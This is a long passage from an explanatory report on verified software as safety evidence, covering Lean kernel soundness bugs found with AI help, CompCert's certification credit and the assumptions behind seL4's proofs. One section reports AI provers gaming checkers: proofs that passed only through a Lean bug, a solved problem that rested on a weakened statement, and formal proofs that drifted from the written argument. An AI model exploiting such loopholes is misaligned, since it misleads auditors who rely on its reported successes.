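In 2026 people began using AI models to search for bugs in the kernels themselves. A search with Claude found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel. On 22 July, a new release of Lean fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that the bug could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement but did not affect people who used comparator.

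Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the false disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote independently in another language, Rust.

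Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the bugs in Lean and nanoda were unrelated. Kiran Gopinathan reported the Lean bug on 28 July, and Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later. The nanoda bug had been public for longer, and its fix came a week before Gopinathan's report, so the newest nanoda would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report.

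This bug was more serious than Hulin's. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned that an attacker could exploit it even against comparator. Brossard's *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026) used it to prove that 0 = 1. The proof passed three of the lower checks: the kernel accepted it at its strictest setting, its list of axioms was empty, and the re-checking tool accepted it too.

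Brossard points out that anyone who had used Lean to produce evidence for Common Criteria or DO-178C could not rely on those proofs until they had re-checked them with a repaired kernel. The French rule about known critical bugs leads to the same conclusion, but only after somebody has published the bug. An evaluator who looked up Lean's known bugs on 25 July would not have found this one. A certificate should therefore come with everything needed to repeat the check, and its owner should plan to repeat it after every kernel fix.

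Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found further mistakes in Lean's kernel using an AI system that specialises in cybersecurity. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated 10 August, lists the repairs. Like the Collatz bug, one other fault in the list could let a false proof past comparator when comparator ran only Lean's own kernel.

The next release, on 21 August, fixed two more bugs that made it possible to prove a falsehood. An OpenAI agent wrote two different false proofs using one bug, and nanoda rejected both. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) records that nanoda, like Lean, accepted the false proof that used the other bug. The release also repaired a memory fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that compiled Lean programs need, and required a newer version of an arithmetic library whose older versions could give wrong results.

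### Do independent kernels help?

De Moura argues that checking with an independent kernel still works despite the Collatz episode. The false proof relied on a separate bug in each of two programs, and current versions would have rejected it. The computer scientist Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is more sceptical and knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Such checkers need stored proofs, which Paulson compares to a spare car that drivers tow everywhere but that won't start when the first one breaks down. Some older proof assistants store no proofs and protect the kernel by letting the rest of the program create theorems only through the kernel's rules.

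The later cases support de Moura more than Paulson, though not completely. According to de Moura, nanoda caught all the mistakes that Selsam found by the start of August, and also caught the agent's two false proofs later that month. However, researchers built those proofs on purpose and knew what they were testing. None of these cases shows an independent checker stopping a false proof that someone submitted as genuine, which is what Paulson asked for.

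The cases also differ in which checker would have helped. In July, a third program, lean4lean, had the same fault as Lean's kernel because its author had adapted that part of the code from the kernel. Nanoda's current version didn't have the fault. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean would have rejected the false proof that nanoda accepted in August. An auditor using only one of the two as a backup would have had the wrong one in one of these cases, so it makes sense to run both.

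Multiplying two kernels' error rates would still be a mistake, because it assumes their errors are independent. If each accepted one bad proof in a thousand, multiplying would suggest that both accept only one in a million. But all these programs implement the same complicated logic, and some share code. Someone with a capable AI model can also search for a bad proof that both kernels accept, like the one in the Collatz example.

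A more ambitious response is to prove the checker correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and verified under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A false statement such as 0 = 1 has no model, so con-leche can't accept it if it runs correctly. A verified checker can also be fast, as con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads.

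This would rule out the kind of programming mistake in the kernel that caused most of the summer's trouble, but not a fault in Lean's compiler or runtime, where *who watches the watchers* reports another memory bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Rust's runtime is very unlikely to share a bug with Lean's, so running both kernels guards against such bugs.

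Some circularity remains, because Lean's official kernel, the one with the bugs, checked the proof about con-leche. This is less worrying because the summer's bugs took carefully constructed input to trigger, so an honest attempt at a proof would be unlikely to hit one by accident. But an AI wrote this proof, and under Lean's manual, it would count as malicious if nobody had reviewed it. The proof also assumes that set theory is consistent, which nearly all mathematicians accept.

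Lean now ships with the proof checkers con-leche, con-ron, lean4lean and nanoda, and one command runs them all alongside the official kernel. The Lean Kernel Arena tests more than a dozen checkers on proofs they should accept and proofs they should reject, though several of the checkers are variants or translations of one another. An auditor therefore has little reason to use only one checker for a theorem of ordinary size.

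### Proofs that nobody can read

When a proof is short, a reader can catch errors that the checker misses. For example, a mathematician reading a two-page refutation of the Collatz conjecture will look for the counterexample. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long and would take more than 35 years to read at 1,000 lines a day, so its credibility depends almost entirely on the statement and the kernels.

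Even running the check is hard for a proof this large. Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at the proof, and the author's computer quickly ran out of memory. The author declined to make any claim about the work until Anthropic provided temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the code compiled. A regulator repeating such a check will need similar equipment, ideally its own.

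Running external kernels is the strongest check, but it is hardest to apply to the largest proofs. De Moura acknowledges that the current method does not scale to very large projects, and one project already exceeds 50 million lines. His team is working on more compact files and on ways to re-check only what has changed. Until that works, a very long AI-written proof may have to depend on fewer kernels than a short one, even though it has more places where a problem could go unnoticed.

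An AI prover can exploit a weakness without intending to deceive. Developers often train these systems by rewarding every proof that the software accepts, whether it uses a loophole or a real argument. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in older versions of Lean that let a command report success although the kernel had not checked the theorem. At least three proofs that the developers of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had counted as successful relied on this bug. In another case they cite, the AI prover Aristotle solved a problem by Paul Erdős because the Lean version was weaker than what Erdős had meant. Nobody noticed the error until the easy proof appeared.

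An English summary of a formal proof may not match the proof, and an auditor faced with millions of lines of code will be tempted to rely on the summary. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, with its Lean version and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written argument. An AI system can change the argument while trying to produce Lean code that compiles.

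A mismatch between the written argument and the formal proof doesn't weaken the Lean theorem, which rests only on the formal proof. It matters if the safety case uses the written argument for something else, such as deciding whether the result still holds after a design change. Suppose the vendor writes that the gateway is safe because it checks each message's sender, but the formal proof depends on a list of blocked message types. The bank might add a new message type, see that the sender check is still in place and wrongly conclude that the proof still applies.

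The Fermat proof had a great advantage because people wrote its one-line statement and mathematicians have agreed for centuries on what it means. A safety theorem is more like the classification of finite simple groups, because it relies on many new definitions that few people have read. The bank would have to define what counts as a payment order, which messages the assistant can send and what it means for the gateway to reject one. It should write these definitions itself, or at least review every line, and settle them before the vendor's AI starts looking for a proof. If the vendor later asks to change a definition because the proof fails, someone at the bank should find out why it fails before agreeing, since the obstacle may be a real way for money to leave an account.

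## Earning certification credit with a verified compiler

A proof about source code applies to the running program only if the compiler correctly translates the source code into machine code. Suppose the vendor has proved that the C source code of the bank's gateway rejects every payment order. If the compiler mistranslates a single comparison, the running gateway may let some orders through, even though the proof is still valid.

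CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its main stages don't make such mistakes. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues at the French research institute Inria released the first public version in 2008, and the German company AbsInt has sold it since 2015. Companies in the nuclear and aviation industries have since used the proof to earn credit with certifiers, so CompCert's record shows how useful such a proof can be in practice.

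### What CompCert's theorem covers

Leroy, Blazy and colleagues (2016), in *CompCert*, state the theorem roughly as follows:

If CompCert compiles a program without reporting an error, any observable behaviour of the compiled code is one the source program allows, except that CompCert may replace undefined behaviour in the source with something more definite.

"Compiled code" here means assembly code, a readable form of machine code. Observable behaviour includes whether the program finishes, crashes or runs forever, and all its inputs and outputs in order. It doesn't include how long the program takes.

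The theorem needs the word "allows" because C leaves some choices to the compiler. Leroy and colleagues give the example of a program that adds the results of two functions, one of which prints "f" and the other "g". C doesn't fix which function runs first, so "fg" and "gf" are both correct outputs. CompCert always calls the second function first, so the compiled program prints "gf".

Undefined behaviour is an error for which the C standard doesn't define what happens, such as writing to the third element of a two-element array. The compiled program might overwrite other data and then do anything. The compiler's guarantee is therefore useful only for programs without such errors, and somebody has to show separately that a program has none.

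The theorem applies only when the compiler finishes without reporting an error. A compiler that rejected every program would therefore satisfy it, so users have to test whether CompCert accepts their code.

### Proving some passes and checking the output of others

CompCert translates a program in 20 stages, called passes, through 11 intermediate languages. One pass simplifies loops, for example, and another chooses processor instructions. Leroy and colleagues gave each language a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what every program in it does. They then proved separately for each of 15 passes that it preserves the program's behaviour. Each proof matches the execution steps the program can take after the pass with those it could take before.

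These proofs form a chain. If the second version of a program does only what the first allows, and the third does only what the second allows, then the third does only what the first allows. Repeating this argument for every pass shows that the assembly code does only what the C program allows.

The final theorem is only about C and assembly code, the two ends of the chain. A mistake in the definition of an intermediate language might make it impossible to prove some pass correct, but it couldn't make the final theorem wrong. If the definition of C or assembly code is mistaken, though, users could be left with a true theorem about the wrong language. The whole proof is 100,000 lines of Rocq and took six person-years.

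For some compiler passes, checking the output is easier than proving the pass correct. Register allocation, for example, decides which values the program keeps in the processor's few registers, its fastest storage. A program that computes (*a* + *b*) × (*a* − *b*) has to keep the sum while it computes the difference. If the allocator gave both the same register, the difference would overwrite the sum, and the program would square the difference. For *a* = 5 and *b* = 3, the answer would be 4 rather than 16.

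CompCert's register allocator has not been proved correct. According to the project's news page, the compiler has checked the allocator's output since version 2.0, released in 2013. The developers proved the checker correct, so a bad allocation leads to an error message instead of a wrong program. Proof-carrying code similarly divides the work between an untrusted producer and a trusted checker, but in CompCert both are inside the compiler. The developers can also replace the allocator with a more sophisticated one without proving anything new about it.

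### What lies outside the proof

Leroy and colleagues list three things the proof doesn't cover. The first is whether the definitions of C and assembly code are right. The second is most of the early processing that turns a text file into the form of C where the proof begins, though the parser has a proof. The third is assembling and linking, in which other companies' tools turn the assembly code into a file the processor can run.

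*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) gives a longer list of parts and covers the bugs that developers had found in each.

| Part that users must trust | Example of a bug |
|---|---|
| Early processing of the C program | CompCert misread which of two variables a name referred to and reserved three bytes instead of four |
| Definition of the assembly language | It left out some registers that certain operations overwrite |
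| Expansion of built-in operations into instructions | Copying a block of memory could silently go wrong on four families of processors |
| Printing of the assembly code | A rarely used arithmetic instruction came out with its inputs in the wrong order |
| Rocq, and the tools that turn Rocq code into a working compiler | No bug known to have caused wrong output |

None of the bugs was in a proved part. The known bugs in Rocq's kernel are unlikely to have led CompCert's developers to accidentally prove a false theorem. Monniaux and Boulmé blame most of the problems on ordinary causes such as a lack of systematic testing. They also think academics pay too much attention to the last row of the table and too little to the others.

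The missing registers show how a proof can depend on a bad definition without anyone noticing. Their omission seems to have done no harm, because CompCert didn't keep lasting data in those registers. But a developer could have added a common optimisation that keeps lasting data there, proved it correct and ended up with a compiler that produces wrong code.

The definition of C matters most when someone combines CompCert with other proofs. The developers of the seL4 operating-system kernel check the output of an ordinary compiler instead of using CompCert, partly because they couldn't be certain that CompCert's definition of C matched the one in their own proofs.

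### Testing compilers with random programs

The best independent evidence about CompCert comes from Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs that each print a single number summarising their variables. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the numbers. If one compiler's number differed from the others, that compiler probably had a bug.

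This method works only if every program has exactly one correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of choice that it leaves to the compiler, and Csmith had to avoid each one or keep it from affecting the result.

Over three years the team reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. They got every compiler to crash and to silently produce wrong code from a valid program. One version of GCC, a widely used compiler, evaluated 1 > 255 as true. They found the following bugs in GCC, LLVM (another widely used compiler) and CompCert.

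| Part of the compiler | GCC | LLVM | CompCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front end, which reads the C program | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Middle end, which does most of the optimisation | 49 | 75 | 0 |
| Back end, which produces the assembly code | 17 | 74 | 2 |
| Not classified | 13 | 43 | A handful of crashes |

All six front-end bugs in CompCert were in parts without a proof and produced wrong code without warning. One affected the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`, which should always be true because `1 && x` is either 0 or 1, but the compiled program returned false. Partly in response, Leroy extended the proof to cover the rules involved.

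The two back-end bugs came from a gap in the definition of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has room for only a 16-bit number, and the definition didn't include that limit. CompCert therefore produced instructions with numbers that were too large. The assembler rejected them, so no faulty program resulted.

After these repairs, Yang and colleagues tested the version of CompCert then under development for about six years of processor time and found no more cases where it generated wrong code. It was the only compiler they tested for which this was true.

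The totals depend on how long the team tested each compiler and how quickly its developers fixed bugs that would otherwise hide others, so they are not a fair measure of reliability. Csmith also left out floating-point numbers, text strings and recursion, among other features. The location of the bugs is more informative. In GCC, optimisation had more bugs than any other part, and it is the part of CompCert that the proof covers most fully.

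Yang and colleagues concluded that verification complements testing but doesn't replace it. They estimated that each bug cost less than $1,000 to find, so an auditor could reasonably ask for this kind of testing alongside a proof.

### Credit and tool qualification in aviation

Certification credit is a certifier's agreement that a piece of evidence may replace or reduce an activity that a standard requires, such as testing. For aircraft software, DO-178C lists objectives, including that the executable program meets its detailed requirements, which developers usually show by testing. Anyone who wants credit for a proof has to say which objective it meets. Two companion documents explain how to do this. DO-330 covers software tools, and DO-333 covers formal methods, including proofs.

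Tool qualification means showing a certifier that a software tool can be relied on for a stated purpose. A developer has to qualify a tool when they use it to skip, reduce or automate a required activity and don't otherwise check its output. Developers usually haven't had to qualify compilers because they test the compiled program anyway.

DO-178C sorts tools by three criteria. The criterion a tool meets and the level of the aircraft software, from A (the most critical) to D, together determine the tool qualification level (TQL). TQL-1 is the most demanding and TQL-5 the least.

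| Criterion | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The tool's output becomes part of the aircraft software, so the tool could introduce an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2. The tool could miss an error, and the developer also relies on its results to drop or reduce some other activity | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3. The tool could miss an error, and the developer relies on it only for the check it performs | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

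For example, a developer might use a program that searches source code for possible divisions by zero. If the program only replaces a manual search, criterion 3 applies. If the developer also relies on its results to remove safety checks from the software, criterion 2 applies.

A compiler whose output nobody checks falls under criterion 1, which requires qualification at TQL-1 for level A software. A separate program that only checks a compiler's output falls under one of the other two criteria and needs much less evidence. This gives developers a reason to check each compilation instead of qualifying the compiler.

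DO-333 lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. If they analyse the source code but the objective concerns the executable program, they must also show that compilation preserves the property. A verified compiler can help them do this. Some tests on the aircraft's computer are still necessary.

### Why Airbus was interested

Airbus had a practical reason to consider CompCert long before anyone qualified it for an aircraft. *Towards Optimizing Certified Compilation in Flight Control Software* (Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues, 2011) describes how the company dealt with compilers it couldn't inspect. Its engineers draw flight-control software as diagrams of standard symbols, such as additions and filters, and a program turns the diagrams into C. Airbus compiled the C code without any optimisation, so that each symbol always produced one of a few known patterns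 of instructions. Its engineers could test those patterns once and then confirm that the compiled program contained no others.

The resulting programs are slow. An addition, for example, takes two instructions to load the numbers, one to add them and one to store the result. If the numbers are already in registers and the next symbol needs the result there, an optimising compiler can use the add instruction alone.

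In this first trial, CompCert reduced the longest possible running time, which matters most for flight control, by 12.0 percent. Airbus's usual compiler achieved 18.4 percent with full optimisation. Airbus could therefore already get faster code without CompCert, but it needed a way to justify optimised code to a certifier. In 2012, Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues reported in *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software* that a second trial on about 3,600 files gave an average reduction of 10.6 percent per task.

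When the compiler optimises code, a symbol no longer produces predictable patterns, so the old method of testing doesn't work. The 2011 paper suggested proving properties of the source code and relying on CompCert's theorem to carry them over to the compiled program. Airbus would then test one compiled pattern for each symbol and use the theorem to extend the result to the others.

### What Leroy expected a certifier to accept

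Leroy and colleagues present the proof as a supplement to the usual evidence about a compiler. In their account, a validation suite, which is a large collection of test programs, provides the normal level of confidence. The proof adds much more confidence in optimisation and code generation, which are especially hard to qualify by traditional methods, but none in the parts of the compiler it doesn't cover.

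They propose other evidence for those parts. CompCert includes an interpreter that runs C programs according to the formal definition of C, so testers can see whether the definition gives the results they expect. A separate tool, Valex, compares the final executable with CompCert's assembly code, which helps catch assembler and linker errors. At the highest levels, a certifier might also ask about the tools that turn the Rocq code into a working compiler. To check selected compilations without those tools, the team was experimenting with running CompCert inside Rocq, which is slower.

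Certifiers also want evidence of how a tool's developers worked, such as a development plan and records of reviews, which even a perfect proof does not include. According to the 2011 Airbus paper, which Leroy co-wrote, the most direct route to certification credit is to qualify CompCert itself as a development tool, but CompCert would then have to meet level A standards for planning, development, verification and documentation.

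### Emergency generators at nuclear plants

The German company MTU makes diesel engines that drive emergency generators at nuclear power plants. If the grid fails, these generators may have to power the systems that control and cool the reactor. The control software has to keep each engine stopped or running at the required speed, as the operator demands. It must comply with IEC 60880, the international standard for software that performs the most safety-critical functions in nuclear plants.

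*CompCert* (Kästner, Barrho and colleagues, 2018) describes how MTU replaced an ordinary commercial compiler with CompCert for this software. New bugs occasionally turned up in the old compiler, and MTU had to assess each one and sometimes change its own code. Once the supplier stopped supporting a version, MTU could either pay the supplier to check that version for newly found bugs or qualify a newer version, and both were expensive.

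The proof was only one part of the evidence for the new compiler:

| Stage | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Preparing the source files, with GCC | A test suite, and an automatic check that the code uses only the features the suite covers |
| Absence of undefined behaviour | Analysis with Astrée, a tool designed to report every possible run-time error |
| Compiling, with CompCert | The proof, plus a public validation suite for the parts it doesn't cover |
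| Assembling and linking, with GCC | GCC's record in use, the validation suite and a comparison by Valex |

MTU also had to qualify Astrée and Valex. Its general strategy required evidence that a tool's developers had followed a structured process and that users' experience with the tool had been good.

Kästner and colleagues don't name any test that MTU dropped for the engine software. MTU tested the software in a simulator and then on a real engine, and together these tests covered every functional requirement. Worst-case processor load fell by about 28 percent and stack memory use by about 40 percent, mainly because MTU switched on optimisation, which it had previously avoided for safety reasons. An ordinary optimising compiler might have achieved similar gains, but MTU would have found it harder to justify.

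The paper gives no financial costs. The technical changes were small: one change to the C code, some hand-written assembly for interrupts, and adjustments to the build process. Several of its authors work for AbsInt, which sells CompCert, Astrée and Valex, so the paper isn't an independent evaluation. It is still useful because it shows how much other evidence MTU needed.

### The first credit in aviation

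AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) announced that CompCert had officially qualified at the beginning of 2026 for use with a new onboard computer for the ATR 42 and ATR 72 regional passenger planes. According to AbsInt, this was the first time anyone could claim certification credit under DO-178C, DO-330 and DO-333 for using a compiler on critical avionics software.

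The credit is for the objective of showing that compilation preserves the properties of the source code, even with optimisation. AbsInt explains that formal verification of the source code can then replace tests of whether the compiled program meets its detailed requirements and copes with abnormal conditions.

To use this credit, developers need a proof that the source code meets a requirement, as well as CompCert's theorem, which carries that result over to the compiled program. The theorem alone can't replace, for example, a test of whether the computer responds correctly to a faulty sensor, because the theorem holds whether or not the source program is correct.

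Besides the proof, AbsInt mentions a Qualification Support Kit, which it says reduces the effort and cost of certification. The announcement doesn't list any tests dropped for the ATR computer or give any costs or savings, so it shows that the credit is available but not how much it saves. The CompCert project's website calls the qualification "a huge effort" by AbsInt, with guidance from Airbus. The qualification came almost 18 years after CompCert's first public release and 15 years after Airbus described its first trial, so a finished proof was not enough to earn credit quickly.

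### Shrinking the trusted base for reactor protection

Recent work at the nuclear company Framatome has reduced the amount of unproved code in CompCert. Framatome's TELEPERM XS platform runs safety systems, including those that shut down a reactor. As at Airbus, engineers draw the control logic as diagrams of standard blocks, and a program turns the diagrams into C. CompCert then compiles the C. Berard and Kreckel (2026) explain in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* that IEC 60880 requires developers to guard against errors from both translations.

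The program that generates the C code has not been proved correct, so Framatome checks its output every time with a second program. This program confirms that the C code contains the same blocks and connections as the diagram, and that each block runs after the blocks that supply its inputs, with special treatment for feedback loops. The two programs share no code, so the same mistake is less likely to affect both.

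This C code copies thousands of small pieces of data one after another, which CompCert handled badly. It treated each copy as a built-in operation that its optimisations couldn't improve, and unproved code at the end of compilation turned each operation into instructions. Monniaux and Boulmé had reported a silent bug in this part of CompCert. Making it more sophisticated might have made the program faster, but users would have had to trust more unproved code.

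Berard and Kreckel describe a way to make the program faster and the trusted base smaller. An unproved routine now suggests which neighbouring copies to merge, and a proved checker confirms that each merger is correct. A new pass, also proved, splits the merged block into pieces that fit the processor's instructions. For example, neighbouring copies of four and five bytes become one nine-byte block, which the processor can load as two four-byte words and a single byte. The code that must still be trusted without a proof only translates each piece directly into instructions.

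In a test with software from a real safety system, this made the code that copies input signals 1.64 times as fast on average. Framatome also reordered some variables so that more copies could merge, which raised the figure to 1.90. Kreckel and Bérard report in *Certified Translation in TXS Core* that the result is about as fast as code from GCC. Framatome still had some practical and administrative work to do before it could include the improvements in its product.

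Berard and Kreckel say the smaller trusted base directly improves the safety case, but they don't expect it to make any of the platform's system tests unnecessary. They add that engineers often simulate the diagrams or prove properties of them, and that reliable translation gives engineers better grounds to apply those results to the running program. It could also make later small changes to a diagram easier to justify, such as those made during a planned shutdown of the plant.

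### Claiming credit for a named objective

Framatome has to keep its system tests because CompCert can't correct a mistake in the control logic. If an engineer set the shutdown temperature too high, CompCert would compile the wrong temperature, and the theorem would still hold. The credit in aviation likewise applies only to the objective of preserving properties during compilation, and the certifier still needs evidence for every other objective before approving the aircraft.

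The bank could use a verified compiler in a similarly limited way. If the vendor proves that the gateway's source code rejects every payment order and compiles it with CompCert, the bank has much better grounds for claiming in its safety case that the compiled gateway does the same. The bank might then drop tests that only repeat the proved property on the compiled program. It would still have to show that the source code has no undefined behaviour, that the assembler and linker worked correctly and that the assistant has no other route to the payment system. It would also have to keep the 20,000 test conversations about data leaks, because neither proof is about leaks. The bank should therefore write down, for each test it wants to drop, what the test was meant to establish and which proof now establishes it.

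## Building a system-level argument on the seL4 kernel

A verified compiler protects a program only during translation. Once running, the bank's gateway shares a computer with other software, and a faulty or hostile program could overwrite its list of blocked messages. The operating-system kernel has to prevent this. seL4 is a small kernel whose developers in Sydney finished a proof of its C code in 2009. Engineers have since used seL4 in aircraft and cars, so its record shows how far a proof about one component can support a claim about a whole system.

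### What the kernel does

The kernel runs in the processor's privileged mode, which gives it control of all memory and devices. Every other program runs in user mode and can access only what the kernel allows. Isolation means that one program can affect another only through channels the designers allowed. Without it, a safety case for the gateway would have to cover every program on the machine, because a fault in any of them could corrupt the gateway.

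Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026), written by one of the kernel's creators, applies the usual estimate of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines and concludes that these systems contain thousands of faults. It describes seL4 as a microkernel: file systems, network software and device drivers run as ordinary programs in user mode, leaving only 10,000 to 12,000 lines in the kernel.

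seL4 controls access through capabilities. A capability is a token, kept by the kernel, that gives a program particular rights to one object, such as permission to read one block of memory. A program without a capability for the gateway's memory can't touch it. The bank could therefore put the assistant's software, the gateway and the driver for the payment network in three separate compartments, and give the assistant a channel to the gateway but none to the driver.

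### From security properties down to machine code

Three security properties are at the top of seL4's chain of proofs. Integrity means a program can't change data without authorisation, confidentiality means it can't learn information without authorisation, and availability means it can't interfere with other programs' access to resources. The developers proved that the abstract specification has these properties. This specification describes what each kernel operation does but not how the code does it.

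The theorems apply only to a system that is set up correctly. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, integrity requires that isolated components have no write access to each other. Confidentiality holds only between domains, which are groups of programs that the kernel runs in separate time slots.

The next link is functional correctness, the theorem that the C code does only what the abstract specification allows. This theorem extends the security properties from the specification to the C code and rules out whole classes of programming errors, such as writing past the end of an array.

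The last link connects the C code to the machine code. The developers compile seL4 with GCC, and separate tools then prove that the machine code does what the functional correctness proof assumes the C code does. Users therefore don't have to trust GCC, just as CompCert's users don't have to trust its register allocator.

Very few seL4 configurations (combinations of processor, board and kernel features) have every link in the chain of proofs. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists the proofs for each one, and Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the verification work, has since announced two more.

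| Configuration | C code matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code matches C code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, on one board (Sabre Lite) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, able to run guest operating systems | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm, able to run guest operating systems | Yes | Yes, complete since August 2026 | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Announced in 2021 but not on the Foundation's list |
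| 64-bit RISC-V, with strict limits on each program's processor time | Yes, since June 2026 | No | No |
| 64-bit x86, the type in most servers | Yes | No | No |

*seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (microkerneldude, 2021) announced the RISC-V result. An auditor who needs that link to binary code should ask the developers which account is current. Small differences between platforms can matter too, since a second 32-bit Arm board, with floating-point support, has only the functional correctness proof. On x86 and ordinary RISC-V, even that proof leaves out the fast path, which is separate code that speeds up common operations.

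All the proofs are for a kernel running on a single processor core. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, a talk for seL4 users, Andronick warns that downloading seL4 doesn't guarantee a verified kernel, and that a system isn't verified just because it's built on one. A safety case should therefore name the exact configuration file and board.

### The cost of the proofs

The first proof of functional correctness took 11 person-years, not counting reusable tools. It was 200,000 lines long for 8,500 lines of C, or more than 23 lines for each line of code. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. Proving the confidentiality theorem took another 3.5 person-years, according to *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018).

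Heiser says that the effort for seL4 was no higher than for traditional high-assurance software, but that only a highly reusable component can justify it. Effort grows with roughly the square of the specification's length. A mainstream kernel has about a thousand times as much code as a microkernel, so if its specification were also a thousand times as long, it would take about a million times the effort under this rule.

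Understanding the main seL4 theorem also takes time. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, told Murray and van Oorschot that it took about a week of work to understand it well enough to give two lectures on it. An auditor with less experience would probably need longer.

### How a true theorem can fail to protect a device

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* describes the trusted base, which on Arm includes about 340 lines of assembly code. This code mainly handles kernel entry and exit and direct hardware access. The proofs assume that it is correct and that it manages the processor's caches properly.

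That assumption was found to be false in July 2026. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a cache maintenance bug in every earlier version. A program with enough capabilities could crash the kernel, and with it the whole system, by requesting cache maintenance on memory that was no longer mapped. Verified 32-bit Arm configurations had the bug too. The theorem about the C code was still true, but it did not rule out this crash.

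The proofs also exclude about 1,200 lines of boot code, since they begin once the kernel is in a correct initial state. If the boot code gave the assistant's compartment a capability it shouldn't have, a kernel that behaved exactly as proved would still let the compartment use it.

The proofs also assume that the hardware matches its formal model. A Rowhammer attack violates this assumption by reading certain memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change their values, which can alter the gateway's memory without any write that the kernel could forbid. The part of the proof about the kernel's own memory accesses is weaker than the rest, because the developers had to work out the necessary conditions themselves and could have missed one.

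Devices that access memory directly are a more common problem. A network card, for example, can copy incoming data into memory, bypassing the protection that the kernel sets up for programs. The proofs assume that such devices are absent or don't misbehave. A hostile driver could make the card copy a packet over the gateway's code.

Many computers have an IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which memory each device can reach. Heiser relies on it to contain unverified Linux drivers running on seL4, but none of the verified configurations covers the IOMMU, so this part of the protection is supported by an engineering argument, not a proof. This matters for AI systems because the accelerators that run large models also access memory directly.

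### Leaks through timing and forgotten registers

Even perfect control over memory doesn't stop every leak. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, which it can read faster than main memory. Suppose a program in one compartment holds a customer's PIN and is written to pass it to a program in another, although no channel connects them. The first program can send a 1 by reading enough memory to push the second program's data out of the cache, and a 0 by doing nothing. The second program times its own reads and takes a slow read as a 1.

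Neither program has read the other's memory, so the confidentiality theorem still holds. The theorem covers only the channels in its hardware model, which leaves out time. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes work on a defence called time protection, which researchers were still verifying in 2026.

The model can also leave out parts of the processor that the kernel never uses. When Murray and colleagues published the confidentiality proof, they warned that it could miss leaks through such parts. Within a month, Anna Lyons found such a leak on the processor for which they had verified seL4. The kernel did not clear a small piece of state when it switched between programs, so one program could use that state to signal to another.

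The July 2026 release fixed a similar fault, an error in how seL4 saved and restored a register on Arm processors running guest operating systems. Verified configurations also had this error. A later version, 17.0.0, resulted from an audit of code that the proofs don't cover. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting several of the issues.

The seL4 Foundation reports no functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, but small defects in every class of unverified code. An auditor can therefore use its list of assumptions to decide where to look. Matching each assumption to a claim also helps. The bank's claim about payments depends on integrity, which a timing leak doesn't affect. A claim that the assistant can't leak customers' data would depend on confidentiality, and the seL4 proofs can't fully support that claim.

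### Restrictions on the design

Developers have to build a product so that the theorem's assumptions hold, which can rule out useful features. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of interrupts, the signals a device sends when it has new data. The confidentiality proof required developers to switch off the delivery of interrupts to programs, so each driver had to keep checking its device instead.

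This is sensible for mutually hostile programs, since seL4 doesn't isolate one group's interrupts from another's. But it is excessive when a product's developers trust all the components and only want to keep their memory separate. A weaker theorem that allowed interrupts might be enough for them, but nobody had proved one. Murray and van Oorschot call proofs a brittle form of evidence because it is hard to say how much assurance is left when one assumption fails.

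They note that one restriction, the separate time slots for domains, might create new timing leaks. The developers had introduced these slots to make the confidentiality proof possible. Until 2026, developers also had to fix the length of every slot before building the kernel, and could not change it while the system was running. Proofcraft says this made the protection hard to use in practice. seL4 15.0.0 lets a system switch between several fixed schedules, for example with long slots during startup and shorter ones afterwards, and the proofs cover this change.

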